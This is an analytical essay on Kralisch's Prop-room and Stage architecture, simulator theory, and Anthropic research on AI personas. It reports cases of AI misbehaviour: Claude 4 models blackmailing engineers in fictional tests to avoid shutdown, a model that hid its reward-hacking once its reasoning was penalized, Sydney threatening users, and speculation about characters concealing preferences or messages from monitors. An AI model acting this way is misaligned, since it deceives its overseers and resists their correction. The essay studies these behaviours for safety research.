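The PSCA is Kralisch's proposal for an agent that works with graphs of this type. He started from the observation that the human brain seems to continuously simulate the current scene, with more detail for whatever matters at the moment. In *The Prop-room and Stage Cognitive Architecture*, he gave the agent two hypergraphs, which are graphs whose links can join more than two nodes. The Prop-room stores general concepts and the relationships between them. For example, it contains a prototype of a tree but no particular tree. A separate memory stores maps and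 specific scenes. The Stage models the scene the agent is in now.

Suppose a hungry agent in a simulated valley has the general goal of finding food. Its senses pick up a round red shape in a tree. The agent finds matching concepts for the fruit and the tree in the Prop-room (it would create new entries if there were none) and copies them to the Stage. It fills in where the fruit is but leaves out most details of the hills behind it, which don't matter for finding food. The Stage also contains the current objective and the agent's prediction from a moment ago. Kralisch thinks this earlier prediction may supply most of the scene, while the senses mainly correct it.

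Some nodes on the Stage now have fairly certain values, such as the position of the fruit. Others are uncertain, including the agent's next action. The agent uses constraint satisfaction to find values for the uncertain nodes that fit the certain ones, much as a person fills in a sudoku. It needs food, and the only food in sight is the fruit straight ahead, so few actions fit, and "find food" becomes "go to that fruit". The agent then predicts the next scene, in which it has taken a step towards the tree, and this prediction causes it to take the step. If what it senses afterwards differs from the prediction, it can learn from the difference.

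Acting on predictions creates a problem that Kralisch doesn't discuss. A hungry agent could make the scene consistent with its goal by walking to the fruit, or by predicting that the fruit is already in its hand. The objective must be able to change the agent's action without changing its beliefs about the fruit. Kralisch allows for nodes that always stay certain, which might be enough, but someone would have to work out which nodes those should be.

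The agent would train in a simulated world that gets harder as it learns. Kralisch thinks designing this world might be the most challenging part of the research, because the early lessons have to produce concepts general enough to build on. For example, researchers could first reward the agent for feeding itself and later cut the link between food and reward. The agent would no longer seek food for its own sake but would still know how to get it when another goal required it. When he discussed the design with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024, Kralisch added that the world must not stay too simple, or the agent could develop a strong tendency to reshape its environment before it understands it.

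### From a small world to the real one

Kralisch doesn't think strict control of a superintelligence is feasible. He would rather work out what alignment means in the simplest setting that can contain it, and then extend it as the setting becomes more complicated. He could think of four ways in which this happens:

- Some of the rules or relationships in the environment change.
- Things the agent already knows acquire a finer level of detail.
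- Something entirely new appears.
- There is more of the same.

If researchers knew how to preserve alignment through each kind of change, they could extend it in small steps from the simulation towards the real world. Kralisch gives the example of an agent that balances helpfulness against non-interference. If people could extend that balance in all four ways, he would feel much better about training an aligned AI of roughly human ability, or slightly above, and consulting it about what to do next.

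The plan resembles a proof by induction, in which one proves the simplest case and then proves that each step preserves the result. Kralisch has done neither yet and describes the ideas as "somewhat low resolution". Extending alignment looks particularly hard because a small change in the environment can change what alignment means. In an almost empty valley, non-interference may only mean leaving another creature's food alone. If the creature learns to talk, non-interference also has to cover lies and threats, which nobody needed to define before.

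Kralisch's list also leaves out changes in the agent. As an agent becomes more capable, it may discover options in the same valley that it had missed before, and it may have behaved well only because it missed them.

People would have a better chance of catching such failures if they could read the agent's reasoning, and this is now the best argument for the PSCA. One commenter on the post doubted that language models with search would become generally intelligent, arguing that human reasoning consists largely of finding constraints and satisfying them. Another shared the doubt but thought a language model does something similar when a user puts the constraints into the question. Language models have since become far more capable without a Stage, so capable reasoning doesn't seem to require one.

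It is uncertain whether people could keep reading the Stage. Kralisch expects it to be fairly easy "provided some adequate understanding of what the different nodes and edges refer to". That condition is demanding because, although researchers may write the first concepts by hand, the agent then adds its own and merges similar ones. Every concept also gets its meaning from its connections to the others, so a node once labelled "fruit" may come to mean something else as its neighbours change. Kralisch writes that it will take more work to find out how coherent and interpretable the agent's knowledge would be. He also allows the action to be influenced by more than the Stage's prediction, so people might read the whole Stage correctly and still not know why the agent acted.

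Perception is another gap in the design's readability, because it will probably need a neural network. If the network mistakes a red ball for a fruit, people can follow all of the agent's reasoning about the fruit but can't see why the network made the mistake. Kralisch suggests that the network could translate what it detects into a limited vocabulary of objects, movements and features such as colour and size, which would make its output easier to check. He also suggests that a mature agent could help improve its own perception, or that the design might not use a neural network at all. Relying on the agent seems backwards, because people would have to trust it before they could fully read it.

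A working prototype would answer some of these questions. Kralisch planned a small Stage and Prop-room for two-dimensional games or a simplified Minecraft. He would either feed in the data directly or leave perception to a separate system. In April 2024 he was working on it, but wrote that this was "not my most efficient activity". That July, he told Claude that he had not yet specified how the Prop-room would learn and didn't know enough to be confident that he was considering the right methods. Some colleagues were interested in collaborating, but he thought he would first need to offer them funding and a concrete research plan.

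When Kralisch pressed Claude to champion one approach, Claude combined several existing techniques, and Kralisch replied that he loved it. The exchange is not much evidence that the combination would work, because Claude tends to be very friendly and encouraging, as Kralisch had warned a reader of *Referential Containment*. The conversation continued with pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, which he left out of the published version. By May 2026, he had not posted a prototype on LessWrong.

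## Language models as simulators, and what Kralisch concludes about AI risk

Simulator theory comes from janus, a pseudonymous researcher who wrote *Simulators* (2022) while at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Earlier writers on alignment had mostly imagined powerful AI as an agent with a goal. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, did not fit that description because it could write convincingly as a person with a plan and then as that person's enemy.

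Such a model is first trained to predict text. It receives the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. Over many texts, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. To produce text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process as many times as needed.

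janus compared the trained model to the laws of physics, which govern a person with plans in the same way as a rock. When a student fails an exam, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't mastered the course material, because another student may pass under the same laws. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator, and the people and things in the text are simulacra. A bad answer may only mean that the text called for a character who gives bad answers.

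A good predictor can therefore simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill up to the limit of its own power, which janus called the prediction orthogonality thesis. janus also argued that the simulator itself has no reason to steer the world towards text that is easier to predict, because in this type of training nobody adds the model's output to the text or rewards it for what happens next. The argument assumes that training produced a pure predictor, and it doesn't cover later training that rewards results.

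### Oracles, agents and Sydney

Kralisch told Petillo that simulator theory is only a model, which he uses because it seems to explain more than the alternatives. Chatbots give better answers when the user says please and thank you, though people who treat them as oracles expect the best answer to any question. Kralisch found Claude 3 more enthusiastic when he described the work as a collaboration. He also mentioned an early GPT model that soon suggested illegal moves when asked to play chess as a chat assistant. The same model played well when the prompt looked like the record of a tournament game, so it had the skill but did not show it when simulating the assistant.

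The idea of an agent fits better, because a chatbot can pursue a task and even object to an interruption. But if the user changes the scene, the old character and its goals disappear, and the model continues the new scene just as readily. Kralisch made an exception for models that developers have tuned heavily towards one character. This exception is large because most people only use language models as tuned assistants.

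His main example of a character nobody asked for is Sydney, the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Sydney threatened a user after learning that he was a tester, refused to admit simple mistakes, and tried to convince one user that a virus might be making their phone show the wrong date.

Kralisch's explanation is that a prompt works as evidence about who is speaking. In the notation of probability,

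P(character | text) ∝ P(text | character) × P(character)

At first many characters fit the text, and each new sentence, including the model's own, makes some of them less likely. Once the model has written something false, more falsehoods become likely because the text now resembles the kind that contains them. A chatbot's text also begins with instructions the user doesn't see. Kralisch suggested that a page of strict rules is evidence for a character who would misbehave without them, so Microsoft's rules may have brought out the behavior in Sydney that they forbade. He offered this as one theory. Nobody outside Microsoft knew how the company had trained the model, so the rules may have had little to do with Sydney's behavior.

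Kralisch took a more general worry from the "Waluigi effect", named after the evil counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. A secret villain can act helpful for a long time, so helpful replies never quite rule out that the model is simulating one, whereas a single open threat rules out a sincere helper. Fiction also has far more villains who pretend to be good than good characters who pretend to be evil. He concluded that the villain will tend to reveal itself if the conversation runs long enough.

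That doesn't follow from the evidence model alone. Suppose the text leaves a 95% chance of a sincere helper who never turns and a 5% chance of a villain who eventually does. However long the conversations run, the villain appears in only 5% of them, and each helpful reply makes it less likely that the current conversation contains one. For villains to appear in nearly every conversation, the helper must also have some chance of turning at each reply, perhaps because the model makes small errors. If that chance were one in a thousand, half the helpers would have turned after about 700 replies. Finding out whether real models drift like this would take experiments, not a count of stories about traitors.

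### Agents need simulators, and simulators produce agents

In April 2024 Kralisch added his own claims that agents tend to develop simulators as part of their thinking and that simulators tend to produce agents.

The first starts from the embedded agent's problem that the world is far larger than its mind. An agent can't store everything it might see, but it can store rules and apply them to the scene in front of it. Kralisch borrowed an example from the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a video of a falling apple is compressed to its first frame and the strength of gravity, g. If the apple starts at rest at height h, its height after t seconds is h − ½gt², so a simulator can redraw every later frame. A better simulator lets the agent store less. Language models face a similar task, because they train on far more text than they could memorize. In Kralisch's own architecture,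 the Stage runs the simulation.

This is plausible for agents that deal with many unfamiliar situations, but simpler agents can work without simulation. A thermostat keeps a room warm without simulating anything, and by Kralisch's own account of cognition, an agent can rely on stored responses while its surroundings stay the same.

He gave two reasons for the second claim. First, people wrote the training text, mostly about people, so a model that predicts it well has to be good at predicting agents. Second, even in a simulator trained on no data about agents, most patterns would eventually die out or repeat themselves, and the ones that remained interesting would be those that maintain themselves, as living things do. For example, a story's hero remains as the story moves from place to place.

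The simulated agents probably come mostly from the training text. A model trained only on weather data would produce storms, which maintain themselves for days without wanting anything. Physics did eventually produce agents, but only after billions of years and much natural selection, neither of which occurs in a chatbot's conversation. Kralisch presented both claims as speculation and wrote that he had no idea whether they were true. He also left open the possibility that matters most for safety, which is that as training improves the simulator, an agent might form inside it that reasons about how to get the predictions right and might develop its own preferences.

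### Why he was more hopeful in 2024

Kralisch had once thought it plausible that transformative AI would arrive by 2050, but in 2024 he told Petillo that he put much of the probability within the next ten years. He also expected a slower takeoff than he once had. Developers could roughly predict how well the next model would do at its training task, so he expected many intermediate systems that people could learn from. A language model also consists of an enormous number of weights that nobody understands, which makes it hard for the model to improve itself by rewriting them. He didn't rule out a fast takeoff later. He called it plausible but highly speculative that a model could still improve quickly by writing better and better notes for itself.

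Kralisch put the chance of doom at over 10% and perhaps at 30%, especially if companies kept racing. He had previously seen catastrophe as more of an inevitability. Misuse had grown from about 2% of his concern to 40%, and the transition to superintelligence made up the other 60%. He had always assumed that people could misuse a powerful AI only after somebody had aligned it, but language models turned out to be useful for weapons or virus research well before that point.

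Kralisch was hopeful because the simulator seemed to have no preference about what it simulated, and the characters it produced were mostly decent. Claude 3 struck him as behaving like a supportive person on a good day. Such characters had common sense, which researchers had long struggled to give machines, and they might refuse to help with dangerous research. He thought an AI trained on increasingly hard games would have given people much less reason to expect ordinary human morality.

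Under janus's thesis, an indifferent simulator will run a cruel character as readily as a kind one, so the claim that its characters are decent needs separate support. Their decency has to come from the training text and from what developers do afterwards.

Kralisch had doubts about both. Training selects for a system that predicts well, but good prediction doesn't reveal what the system is trying to do, and a capable system might hide its preferences. He knew of no clear evidence that any model did this. A character might also realize that it is in a simulation and steer the text to keep itself in charge. Reading the text wouldn't necessarily expose a plot, because language models are so sensitive to style that two of them might exchange meanings through word choices no human reader would notice. He also worried that characters would follow the conventions of stories, in which something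 usually has to go wrong.

Kralisch wanted developers to pause, or at least slow down, so that researchers could find out whether language models can get people safely through the transition or they need to build something more readable first. He has posted no newer forecast on LessWrong, but his Manifund profile still lists simulator theory "as per janus" among his interests.

### When training rewards results

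Others had drawn a stronger conclusion from simulator theory than Kralisch did. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, once told an audience of newcomers that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions, is what makes a language model dangerous. He argued that if developers used only a little of it, the model would remain a simulator, and they could safely build superhuman helpers.

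Gillen later retracted this. A helper that does research beyond human ability has to overcome obstacles nobody has met, so it must choose actions based on their expected results. That is a form of pursuing goals, and a system that pursues goals can have the wrong ones, however it learned to pursue them. Using less reinforcement learning therefore makes a model safer mainly by making it less capable. Gillen still thought that a faithful simulation of a particular person would share that person's goals, but expected nobody to build one because doing so would reduce performance too much.

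In the comments, somebody objected that a system could be very good at pursuing goals and still pursue different ones in different contexts, as language models do. Gillen thought this would be unstable, because a person who ignored free money every Tuesday would be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change. This argument works best for a system that remembers its past behavior. A chatbot that starts each conversation without memory of the last has little opportunity to reconcile its goals, though training might reconcile them instead. An agent that works for weeks and keeps notes has both the opportunity and a reason to do so. Kralisch's observation that the model drops one character for another is therefore less reassuring about long-running agents than it was about the chatbots of 2024.

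Petillo continued the discussion at the tenth camp, where he and his teammates asked which part of a mixed system controls its behavior. In their chess example, a network that imitates grandmasters will copy their mistakes, while one trained by rewarding wins will try to win, though both look like agents to an opponent.

In *Aligning Agents, Tools, and Simulators* (2025), the team applied the distinction to an AI that trades stocks. An agent-first system uses its knowledge of people as a tool for making money. Its developers can penalize only the insider trading they detect, so the penalties also reward it for avoiding detection. A simulator-first system does what its character would do. A decent character will mostly refuse to trade on inside information but may give in under enough pressure, as people do. The team rated the agent-first system as much more dangerous and suggested that the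 order of learning matters, because a simulator picks up a broad range of human values before it acquires any particular goal.

One commenter pointed out that humans aren't aligned either, since they have their own goals and make poor slaves. The team agreed but said it had meant only the danger of a system that pursues some alien goal without limit, which is a much narrower claim. A simulated person with ordinary ambition might be harmless as a trader but still a bad choice to run thousands of copies of itself or to hold power that no person has ever held.

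Another commenter saw no reason to treat the two ideas as opposed, since a simulator of humans simulates agents. The team largely agreed, but thought that reinforcement learning adds something else. It guessed that an agent forms in the later layers of the network and uses the simulation in the earlier layers, at first deferring to it and gradually taking control. The team had made only a quick check of which layers change late in training.

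It also scored four published experiments by which view explained them better, and the two views tied at eleven points each. The team admitted that its selection of experiments was arbitrary. In the experiment that most strongly favored the agent view, researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Few characters in the training text behave like that, but it is what one would expect from a system that learns whatever earns the reward. This experiment was also the only one of the four that applied reinforcement learning to the model's reasoning.

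### Characters in newer models

The best evidence for the simulator view comes from training models on bad behaviour. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic describe models that learned to write insecure code and then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. They explain that training on an example makes the assistant more like whoever would have written it, and a person who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways.

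A good test supported the explanation. When researchers trained a model on the same insecure code but changed the prompt so that the user asked for it, the model did not become malicious in general. The code was no longer evidence of anything bad about its author. This result applies Kralisch's point about prompts as evidence to training, and supports it much better than the Sydney case did.

Marks and colleagues also report that models represent the assistant internally with the same features they use for other characters. When researchers activate a feature that responds to sarcastic people in ordinary text, the assistant becomes sarcastic. A stranger sign is that a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

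None of this rules out an agent behind the character. The authors contrast a model that plays the assistant for its own purposes, like an alien creature wearing a mask, with one that runs the assistant as an operating system would and has no goals of its own. They do not know how completely the character explains an assistant's behaviour, and Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive training after the prediction stage might make future models less like characters. The first part of Kralisch's hope, that the simulator is indifferent, therefore remains unproved, and the trend in training counts against it.

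The second part is more encouraging because developers can improve the character. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The models misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers concluded that safety training had left gaps where the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction would. Kralisch had worried about this in 2024.

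The researchers therefore generated fiction about AIs that behave admirably, without any scenes of blackmail, and trained the model on it together with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which suggests that rewarding a model for results need not erase its good character. A model that blackmails people in 19% of tests is still far from safe, though the researchers expected more training of this kind to help.

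Direct practice was less reliable. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, averaged over three tests. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour at least as much with a much smaller set of conversations in which the user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. This would be expected if the model learns what sort of character it is playing, since good advice reveals more about a character than a bare refusal.

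But a character who is kind in conversation may act differently when it has work to do. Nearly all the training meant to make Claude 4 harmless consisted of chats in which the model could not use tools, and this training didn't carry over well to tests in which the model acted on its own. Adding tool descriptions to the same chats and varying the instructions reduced misbehaviour substantially, even though the tools didn't help with the requests. Kralisch had formed his good opinion of Claude 3 by talking to it, which was weak evidence of how such a character would act as an agent.
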